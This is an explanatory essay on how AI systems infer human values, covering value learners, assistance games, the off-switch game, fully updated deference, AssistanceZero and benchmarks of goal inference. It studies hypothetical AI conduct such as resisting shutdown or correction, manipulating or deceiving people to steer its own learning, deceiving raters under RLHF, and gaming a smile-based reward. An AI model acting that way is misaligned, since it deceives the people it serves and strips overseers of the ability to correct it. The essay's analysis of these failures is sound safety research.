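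The method works best for outcomes that damage nearly everything people care about. Someone who has never thought about an asteroid strike would still lose their health, home and family in one, so the AI doesn't need to know exactly how much each of these matters. De Font-Reaulx finds this reassuring, and he is probably right that a normal attitude to catastrophes is among the easier things to infer. The calculation becomes harder when an outcome satisfies one basic want and frustrates another. A drug that ended grief would spare people a lot of pain, but many might feel that it took something away from their love for the dead. To predict whether they would want the drug, the AI would have to know how they weigh the two, which they may never have had to decide.

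He also claims to refute the view that human values are irreducibly complex. He shows that many wants depend on other wants, but not how many basic ones there are. If there were hundreds, each would still have to come from somewhere other than the formula. The confident guess about Macron's cousin relies on humans having similar bodies and basic wants. One human can assume this about another, but an AI has to learn it.

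This applies to the smiley faces too. People mostly like to see a smile because it signals that someone is happy, so an AI that knew this would not value a molecular smiley face. But it could know this only if it already had the right concept of happiness among the basic wants, which is the category Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about false beliefs. If a man wants to smoke only because he wrongly thinks it barely affects his health, the formula correctly gives smoking a high value for him. The AI still has to decide whether to help him smoke, just as it had to decide whether to give Fred the empty box.

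### Predicting choices when conditions change

Using the formula also requires knowing what the person believes, which behaviour may not reveal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how far an observer can predict an agent's choices under new conditions. They had AI agents in mind, but the result applies to anyone who acts on a model of the world. Their assumptions favour the observer, who knows the agent's goal and sees how each choice turns out. The agent always does what it thinks best and, under familiar conditions, correctly predicts the effects of its choices. The only unknown is what the agent expects to happen when the conditions change.

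In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Under familiar conditions, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, so it prefers B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure, and of these, half do well on A and all do well on B. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The researchers describe two sets of beliefs the AI might hold, both of which fit everything anyone has observed.

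| | Do well on A | Do well on B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| Everyone has good blood pressure, first set | 20% | 80% | B |
| Everyone has good blood pressure, second set | 80% | 40% | A |

The two sets differ over what the second drug would do for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure used to be poor. Nobody has seen those patients with good blood pressure, so the observer has to allow for any share of them doing well, from none to all. The success rate the AI expects could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for B and from 20% to 80% for A. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

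Bellot and colleagues proved that, in general, an observer can rule out a choice only if the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that choice. If 90% of patients had always had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for B and 45% to 55% for A, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Prediction therefore works well when the conditions in the new situation were already common. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the ranges. However, if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any choice, no matter how much past behaviour they have seen.

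The observer can infer less if the agent's goal differs slightly from the one the observer measures. In the original example, the AI could believe that B's advantage over A is anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, and a good measured result is also good by that standard at least 90% of the time, the range widens to between −64 and +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's standard relates to the measured result, past behaviour is no use.

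These limits apply to predicting what someone will choose, which an AI doesn't always need to do in order to help. If it knows that a doctor wants her patients to recover, and it understands the second drug better than she does, it can recommend the right treatment without knowing which she would have picked. But it may misread her wants if it has to infer them from choices she made under unfamiliar conditions. If she chooses A, she may be acting on the second set of beliefs, or she may care about something other than recovery, such as cost.

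### What language models have learned

In 2006 both sides were arguing about systems that nobody could build, but language models now provide some evidence. They learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they want, complain about what they got and argue over hard cases. If asked whether a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would fulfil Hibbard's plan, a current model will answer no and explain why, although it has probably seen few labelled examples of smiley faces. It can also explain why a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

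This counts against part of what Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories*. He argued that the real problem of Friendly AI was "one of communication", because training data could not fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". He compared Hibbard's plan to making a chess program by showing a neural network winning and losing games, and said that AI had turned out not to be so simple. Later results weakened this comparison. By 2016 one of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned first from experts' moves and then by playing against itself, could win 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, without looking ahead. But Go is an easier case than goodness, because its rules determine who has won.

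Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that he always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and only doubted that it would care. That describes much of his writing but doesn't fit this passage well. In Hibbard's design, whatever the recogniser has learned becomes the AI's goal, so a better recogniser would give it a better goal. If engineers can build a good one while the AI is still weak enough to correct, they have overcome one of the obstacles Yudkowsky described. His defenders doubt that today's models are good enough. People's values change as they reflect on them, and a model can predict what most people would say about a case like Terri Schiavo's without being able to predict what they would conclude after more thought. A model that predicts approval will also have learned that people approve of flattery and of things they have misunderstood.

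A language model that scores highly on a test of moral judgement could still be a poor guide for choosing plans. Suppose it judges correctly whether a plan is excellent 99.9% of the time, and an AI uses it to judge a million plans, of which 100 are excellent. The model approves nearly all of those 100, but also about 1,000 others by mistake. An AI that picked an approved plan at random would have only about a 9% chance of getting an excellent one. If it searched for the plan with the highest rating, it could do even worse, because the plans with extreme ratings may be the ones the model misjudges most badly.

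Yudkowsky made a similar point about an AI that recognises human smiles without error and has the goal of producing them. It will please its programmers for as long as that is the easiest way to make them smile. Once it has better technology, it can wire their faces into smiles instead.

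## Acting on an uncertain picture of what people want

An AI that infers wants from behaviour usually ends up with several possibilities, and it still has to act, even if it only waits. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence 21* compares the AI to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. That person would act on their best guess while trying to learn more about her. A machine needs an exact rule for doing this, and one early rule could give the machine a reason to influence what it learned.

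### The sandwich drone

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, in a paper called *Learning What to Value*. Researchers call such an agent a *value learner*. It gives each utility function U a probability that depends on its history h, which is everything it has done and observed. It then chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | past, a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

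The first sum runs over every history that might follow the action, and the second over every utility function in the pool. For each history, the agent works out how probable each utility function would then be and uses those probabilities to weight the functions' scores for that history.

Suppose a drone has to bring a woman a sandwich and assigns equal probability to her being at home or at work. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, delivering to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking where she is subtracts 0.1. Setting off without checking has an expected value of 0.5. If the drone checks first, it will deliver to the right place, so under Dewey's rule checking has an expected value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that judged its future deliveries by its present uncertainty would value a delivery to either place at 0.5, even after learning where she was. It would therefore value checking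 at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and never check.

A value learner therefore has to judge its actions by what it will believe later, but it may be able to influence those beliefs. Suppose the designer told the drone to treat the woman's reply to a text message as proof of where she is. Delivering to her office is now worth only 0.7, because the longer flight wears out the battery. Asking a neutral question leads to an average score of 0.85, ignoring any penalty for asking. If the drone instead writes "You're at home, aren't you?" and she says yes without thinking, it expects a score of 1 but delivers the sandwich to an empty house.

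A better drone would give her reply less weight, because leading questions get unreliable answers. But it could also text her that her kitchen was flooding. She would rush home, and the drone would then be right about where she was.

### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when an agent gains by steering what it learns about its own values. In its example, an agent can either bake one cake or kill three people, and thinks there is a 50% chance that cakes are good and a 50% chance that deaths are. If it doesn't ask which is good, it will kill the three people, because it expects a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from the deaths and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the cake.

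| The answer the agent expects | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 1.5 |
| "Cake is good" | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Death is good" | 3 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the agent avoids the question and kills three people. It goes wrong because it can foresee the answer but keeps its probability at 50% until it hears the answer. Armstrong's remedy was a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it gives each utility function now must equal the average probability it expects to give that function afterwards. An agent that met this condition and foresaw the answer "cake" would already believe that cakes are good, so it would bake the cake whether or not it asked.

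Armstrong then found a case that this condition doesn't rule out. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder one, but won't find out whether cakes or deaths are easier until just before it acts. It expects 1.5, because it will make three of the easier option and has an even chance of being right. A reliable source offers to tell it that the good option is the harder one. If it listens, it will make one of the right thing, which is worth 1, so it has a reason not to listen. The case still meets the condition, because the agent's average probability that cakes are good is 50% whether or not it listens. To exclude such cases, the condition has to hold given any other fact the agent might learn. Armstrong admitted that it wasn't clear how to build an agent that met this stronger condition.

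He also described an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its programmers replace utility function u with v, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The two added terms compensate the agent exactly, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or by encouraging it. Before the change it maximises u. Armstrong acknowledged the drawback that the agent would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. For example, if its operators planned to switch the sandwich drone to delivering medicine tomorrow, it would burn the medicine today to keep a sandwich warm.

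### Assistance games

These agents treat people as a source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. She knows θ. The robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

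In the game, the shared reward gives the robot the goal of helping the human get what she wants, rather than wanting the same things for itself. A robot that watched people every morning could infer a reward function that favours drinking coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She can make two items first, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips.

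| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot concludes and makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | She prefers paperclips: 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She likes both equally: 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she were alone, she would make two paperclips. With the robot watching, she does better by giving up 0.04 to show it that her preference is weak. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody were watching, so it leaves out this kind of teaching.

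A robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary actions as lessons. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with shared rewards, such a robot does worse than one that takes a teacher's actions at face value. This favours a literal reading when the designer is unsure whether people are teaching.

### When to ask

The robot can also ask. After the woman in the earlier example had chosen three apples, the AI was 95.26% sure that she preferred apples to oranges. Suppose it is about to buy her fruit. The right fruit scores 1, the wrong fruit scores −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts her.

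Guessing: 0.9526 − 0.0474 = 0.905

Asking: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Guessing is very slightly better. If a mistake is worth −10, perhaps because she is allergic to one of the fruits, guessing is worth only 0.9526 − 0.474, or about 0.48, and the AI should ask. In general, if asking reduces the payoff by c and a mistake is worth −L, the AI should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above c / (1 + L).

| Cost of a mistake | The AI should ask if its chance of error is above | Apples she must choose before it stops asking |
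|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.91% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 7 |

The last column rises slowly because each apple multiplies the odds by 2.72. Two more apples are enough to justify a guess when the penalty for a mistake is ten times as large. But this assumes the AI knows how she chooses, and a small doubt about that can matter more than the amount of evidence. If the AI allows a 1% chance that she tends to pick the fruit she likes less, no number of apples can make it sure enough to guess when the penalty is 10.

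The calculation also assumes that her answer is correct. If she sometimes misunderstands the question or says yes to be polite, asking is worth less, and the AI may do better by acting on its own estimate.

### The off switch

Switching a machine off is a drastic way of telling it that it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to allow it. The robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass her, announce the plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its incentive to wait is

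Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets a plan of value U go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth, on average, 8 − 4 = 4. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good or bad.

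The result depends on a link between her decision and the plan's value. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 4. Real people's decisions fall somewhere between random and perfectly matched to the plan's value.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | How often she must judge correctly for waiting to be as good |
|---|---|---|
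| 80% | 4 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 98% |
| 100% | 10 | Always |

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable a person must be for it to have a reason to defer to her. The last row matches the paper's result that a robot certain of what the human wants should defer only if she is perfectly rational. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will treat an adult the same way.

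When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrides the robot)

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely she is to allow a plan when its value rises slightly. The robot does better by waiting if it is uncertain enough, and her decisions follow the plan's value closely enough, to make up for the times she overrides a good choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when people have limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

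A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A robot can have reason to defer to a person even when it knows exactly what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it could still lack some fact that she has. For example, Nadia's AI may know that she wants to get to work quickly, but not that her bicycle has a puncture.

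### Deference that ends

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model is limited in an important way, since the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to relying on uncertainty at all. Once the AI has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to keep deferring to them. Because it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off now.

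Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is badly wrong about what people might want. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.) The AI believes they want the universe filled with either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch, and it concludes that people don't want blue paperclips. The values below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the best possible result.

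| What the AI does next | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue their own goals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stays on, finds out which they want, then makes it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the AI had only the first three options, it would let people switch it off. The fourth option is better by the AI's own standard but disastrous for everyone else.

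The example doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the human presses the switch only when doing so improves the result by the standard the robot is trying to meet. The programmer presses it because she doesn't want paperclips or staples. The AI has ruled out that possibility, so it can only explain her action as a mistake.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the post reproduces, Russell replied that such an AI could exist only if someone had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to every other human goal. An AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It would also announce its plan to stay on and keep observing, as it would any other plan, unless it was sure that people wouldn't mind. Russell added that if the AI ended up with a goal 0.1% different from the right one, meaning that people got at least 99.9% of what they could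 have had, they would probably still do far better than without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought any learning rule that anyone could currently state would by then have led the AI to a goal far from what people value. If someone found the right rule, the AI could safely run things by itself, but its uncertainty would still not have made it willing to accept correction.

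According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that they can't correct. If it couldn't, the AI would know what people want and act on it, so the end of deference would be harmless. But a designer can avoid Russell's zero probabilities and still have this problem, because the AI also needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes. An AI whose model left out procrastination put the odds at 22,000 to 1 that Nadia wanted to keep her library book. Suppose she now tells it to return the book, and it assumes that people say what they want 99% of the time. Her request divides the odds by 99, which leaves them at about 222 to 1, so the AI keeps the book even though it never ruled out that she wanted to return it.

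Yudkowsky is therefore right that uncertainty can't make up for a bad model of people, but it can still be useful while the AI is learning. An AI that asks about risky plans gives its designers more chances to notice that its model is wrong, and people who form new wants will keep giving it something to learn. How much this helps depends on whether the designers can correct the model before the AI becomes confident in it.

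### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns them both 1 point, and each wrong change loses them 1.

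Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method. Early in training, the assistant mostly placed blocks in the wrong positions, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that an assistant rewarded this way might stop the person from building in order to do it all itself.

Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next and how well things are going, and it also suggests moves. A search then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. The researchers tested the assistants with simulated people building houses not seen in training.

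| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitates recorded players | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitates recorded players | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitates recorded players | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
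| Imitates and plans ahead | Predicts the person's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | Also trained to copy an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house four times, in random order after a practice round: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others in the same row.

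The choice of simulated people mattered as much as the algorithm. One simulated person was roughly noisily rational, as much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are. It completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%, and it predicted real people's moves very poorly. Assistants trained with such near-optimal builders did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best simulated partner combined planning with imitation of only five people, recorded over 18 sessions. These experiments support the worry about wrong models of people, in a setting where a bad guess results only in a misplaced block.

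The experiment shows that a machine can act usefully while unsure of a complicated goal. But each person had one fixed goal and could see it, and the researchers could count how many blocks were right. The experiment also didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, another would try to help over several messages, and a third would judge whether the task was done. This would give the helper a reason to ask questions when the request was unclear.

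### Agents that act without being asked

Commercial assistants now face such decisions outside games. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects. The AssistanceZero assistant also acts without instructions, but the person can break a misplaced block in a second, whereas a user can't take back an email that an agent has sent to their employer.

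The rule for when to ask suggests that such an agent should reorder someone's usual coffee without asking but check before it buys a non-refundable airline ticket. If an agent makes 100 small decisions a day and asks about all of them, its user will soon approve everything without reading it. The agent then learns nothing about what the user wants from those approvals. When deciding whether to ask, the agent should therefore also consider the harm a question does to later answers.

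OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Under the revision, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is. This is close to the assistance-game view, in which an instruction is evidence about a goal, and to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treated what programmers typed as evidence about Friendliness. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, such as a man who asks for an apple but has forgotten that he is allergic to that variety.

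A model that treats instructions as evidence could use its confidence about what someone really wants to justify ignoring what they said. The Model Spec limits this risk by keeping the approach within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. In the off-switch game, the robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes certain about what the human wants. A requirement to accept oversight is meant to apply however certain the model is, so in principle it addresses this problem. But the model has to learn the requirement through training, and writing it down doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

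### Changing what people want

An AI can satisfy someone by giving her what she wants or by changing her wants to fit what it has. Suppose a woman values an apple at 10 and an orange at 4, and the AI can get apples on only one day in five. If it brings oranges on the other days, the fruit is worth an average of 5.2 a day to her. If it could gradually persuade her to value an orange at 9, it could bring her one every day. The daily average would then be 9 by her new standard but 4 by her present one, so the AI has a reason to persuade her only if it uses the new standard.

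Assistance games avoid this temptation by assuming that θ never changes. The AI gains nothing by altering her opinion of oranges, because the score still uses the original θ. But people do change their minds. If she grew tired of apples on her own, the AI would have to explain her new choices as mistakes or as evidence that it had misjudged her all along. To do better, the designer has to decide which changes count as her own, and her behaviour alone may not be enough to tell.

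A machine that learns by asking has subtler ways to influence people. Armstrong lists several, including choosing whom to ask, asking when they are tired, and using leading questions. In the trolley problem, most people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it. The two cases have a similar structure, so an AI that had to generalise from simple examples could also present whichever one got the answer it preferred.

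An AI must allow for people's errors to infer correctly what they want, and it can use the same knowledge to exploit those errors. The woman who joined a gym and never went halves the value of anything one step away. If she is offered a gain of 2 now in exchange for a loss of 3 at the next step, she will accept, because she values the deal at 2 − 3/2 = 0.5. She ends up losing 1 each time. A seller's AI could repeat the offer every month, and each acceptance would look like consent.

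A helpful AI could use the same knowledge to solve her problem. At the gym door, exercising is worth −1 to her and going home is worth 0. Suppose that when she joins, she agrees to forfeit a deposit worth 2 whenever she goes home instead of exercising. Going home is then worth −2, so she exercises. The deposit costs her nothing as long as she keeps to her plan.

Some existing training methods push models towards using this knowledge as the seller does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, which rewards the model for deceiving them. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person wants instead of on her rating, so the model gains nothing by fooling her into approving a bad result. For a language model, this holds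 only if the judge that scores it is harder to fool than the person. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest checking computer code with tests that the user can't see, but career advice has no such test.

Judging results perfectly would not stop the AI from manipulating people by lying to them. It could get the woman to exercise by falsely telling her that the gym was about to close. If the score counts only her health and her time, the lie works as well as the deposit and costs less. The AI would avoid lying only if θ included her wish not to be deceived. Most people have that wish, but they can't object to deception they haven't noticed, so an AI that learned only from watching them would see little evidence of the wish.

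## Checking whether the inference worked

People often can't tell when an AI has misread them, so somebody has to check its conclusions. In the LessWrong thread on Chalmers, the commenter with a background in software testing doubted that anyone could. He had suggested that an early AI should learn human values by questioning people and experimenting on them. Another participant pointed him to the idea that scanning their brains could give an AI a more accurate answer.

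### A correct reading or a bug?

The tester imagined the AI scanning him and reporting that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, which he denies. Either the AI is right about what he wants or it has a bug, and he saw no way to tell which. He wanted people to keep answering the AI's questions for "at least the first ten thousand scans or so", and thought it would take decades of experience before anyone could trust a scan over introspection.

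His opponent thought designers should make the AI correct "on strong theoretical grounds" and use tests only to check the theory's assumptions, where testing is possible. He argued that the AI has to give better answers than the person even when the two disagree, and that it will face some questions nobody can put to a human.

A long run of successes is weaker evidence than the tester hoped. If 10,000 scans in a row passed an independent check, he could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.03%, but only for cases like those he had checked. A powerful AI would also have to judge cases nobody has faced, such as the scorpion in the bedroom. His opponent's position had a larger gap, because the opponent admitted that nobody knew how to build an AI on such a theory.

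They came closer to agreement when the tester restated the theoretical approach in his own terms. Programmers would write a fairly simple program that does science well, prove that it meets its specification, and let it study people instead of telling it how brains work. Humans would then only need to spot-check its findings. The tester called this "actually a pretty good argument". His opponent said it was much closer to what he meant, although he thought "scientist" was probably the wrong word and had no idea what kind of system could do the job.

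Another participant had already raised a difficulty for this compromise. Programmers may be able to prove that a learning algorithm works as specified, but he did not see how they could prove that what it learns is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem adds a second difficulty, because even a perfect scientist would need a normative assumption to separate wants from mistakes, and a proof that the program does good science would not cover that assumption.

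We therefore still need to test the finished inference. Elsewhere on LessWrong, someone argued that a test might show that an AI has the wrong values but could never show that it has the right ones, because we don't know what our values are. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and each would miss a certain kind of error.

| Test | What passing it shows | An error that would pass |
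|---|---|---|
| Predict choices the AI hasn't seen | It can forecast behaviour in familiar conditions | It has only copied the person's habits |
| Recover a goal that somebody already knows | Its method works on tasks like this one | It misreads people whose goals nobody set |
| Predict or act well in new surroundings | It has learned more than a habit | It is wrong about something that these surroundings don't affect |
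| Agree with human observers | It interprets people as other people do | It shares the observers' mistakes |
| Win the person's endorsement after reflection | The person accepts its account | It has talked them into accepting it |

### Predicting choices the AI hasn't seen

A researcher can hide some of a person's choices from the AI and see whether it predicts them. One such score is the share of routes in Google Maps where the prediction matches the route taken. The test is easy to run and doesn't require the researcher to know what the person wants, but for the same reason it can't confirm that the AI inferred those wants correctly.

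Maya turns left towards the bakery on 90% of mornings. An AI that has correctly inferred that she wants bread will predict a left turn every day and be right 90% of the time. A rule that always predicts "left" gets the same score, and so does a model that reverses her goal, assuming she wants to avoid the bakery and usually fails.

Language models don't always do well even on this test. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compared ways of predicting people's next choices from their earlier ones. On four datasets, including ones about cars and beer, a language model simply given the earlier choices in its prompt fell behind by up to 17 percentage points. On the other datasets, it improved about as fast as a statistical learner that updated by Bayes' rule, but it started lower.

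### Recovering a goal that somebody already knows

A better test uses behaviour whose goal the researcher knows. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) did this with 24 toddlers aged 18 months. An adult acted out problems in front of each child. In one, he accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it unsuccessfully. In the control version, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. A child who had only learned to pick up fallen objects would return it both times.

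In six of the ten tasks, the children gave the relevant help significantly more often when the adult had a problem than in the control version. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. About 84% of the helpful acts came within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or said anything.

One task separated the adult's goal from his method. He dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and tried to reach it through the hole, unaware that the box had a flap in its side. Children opened the flap and got the spoon out for him. They had worked out what he wanted and used knowledge he lacked to help him, as an AI would have to do for Fred and his diamond.

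Three young human-raised chimpanzees helped reliably only when a person was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to recognise. A child or chimpanzee that does nothing may not have understood the goal or may not have wanted to help, so these results could understate how well the children and chimpanzees understood people's goals.

Adults can find it hard to identify a more specific want. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people each questioned a language model playing a shopper with one of 15 products in mind. After up to 15 turns, their first choice was right 48% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random guess. Their success ranged from 18% for a travel mug to 67% for an antacid. An AI that scored 60% on this task would still often be wrong, but it would do better than the participants did on average.

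In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of possible goals and some of the steps an agent took towards one of them. The agents stacked blocks, moved around a campus, delivered packages or worked robots on a dock. The researchers compared the models with an older method that identifies each goal's landmarks, which are the steps every route to that goal must include, and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks complete. The table shows how often each method's answer included the true goal.

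| Method | 10% of steps visible | 30% | 70% | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting landmarks | 45% | 59% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

GPT-OSS appears to do best when few steps are visible, but a method could return several goals as equally likely, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if it included the true goal. With 10% of the steps visible, GPT-OSS returned an average of 4.9 goals out of about 14.5, and a random selection of that size would include the true goal about a third of the time. The landmark-counting method returned an average of only 1.3.

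The change along each row is more informative than any single score. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, which suggests it relied on what agents usually want rather than on what this agent did. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model when the researchers ran the tests, did use the evidence but still missed about a fifth of the goals when it could see every step. The models may have done worse because the required format made them give their scores before explaining them.

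A model can also recommend the right thing for the wrong reason. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that recommends flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three new flights, then sees which one the user preferred. Each user had fixed weights on departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers compared three versions of a small language model with an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

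| Version of the model | Agreement with the ideal assistant |
|---|---|
| Before training on the task | Near chance (33%) |
| Trained on the users' true choices | 69% |
| Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | 84% |

Training on the user's true choices probably worked less well because the first few rounds often don't contain enough information to predict them. A true choice may depend on a weight that hasn't yet been revealed, whereas the ideal assistant's recommendations show what to conclude from the available evidence.

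Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes, which are simple statistical read-outs of a model's internal state, to estimate what each model had inferred about a user's weights. They fed these estimates to the ideal assistant's decision rule. The model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations did about as well as its inferences allowed. The model trained on true choices held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations, so someone who saw only the recommendations would have underestimated what it had learned.

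Tests with known goals can expose a method that doesn't work, but they leave out much of what makes inferring goals difficult. The simulated flyers always chose their favourite flight, and the adult with the marker made his problem obvious. Real people procrastinate and overlook things, so an AI with a poor model of human error could pass all these tests and still wrongly conclude that Nadia wants to keep her library book.

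### Moving to new surroundings

If an AI has correctly inferred what someone wants, the inference should still be useful when conditions change. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) shows that an inference can do much better at predicting unseen choices than at this test. Seven language models, the agents being observed, chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the researchers fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never below 88.9%.

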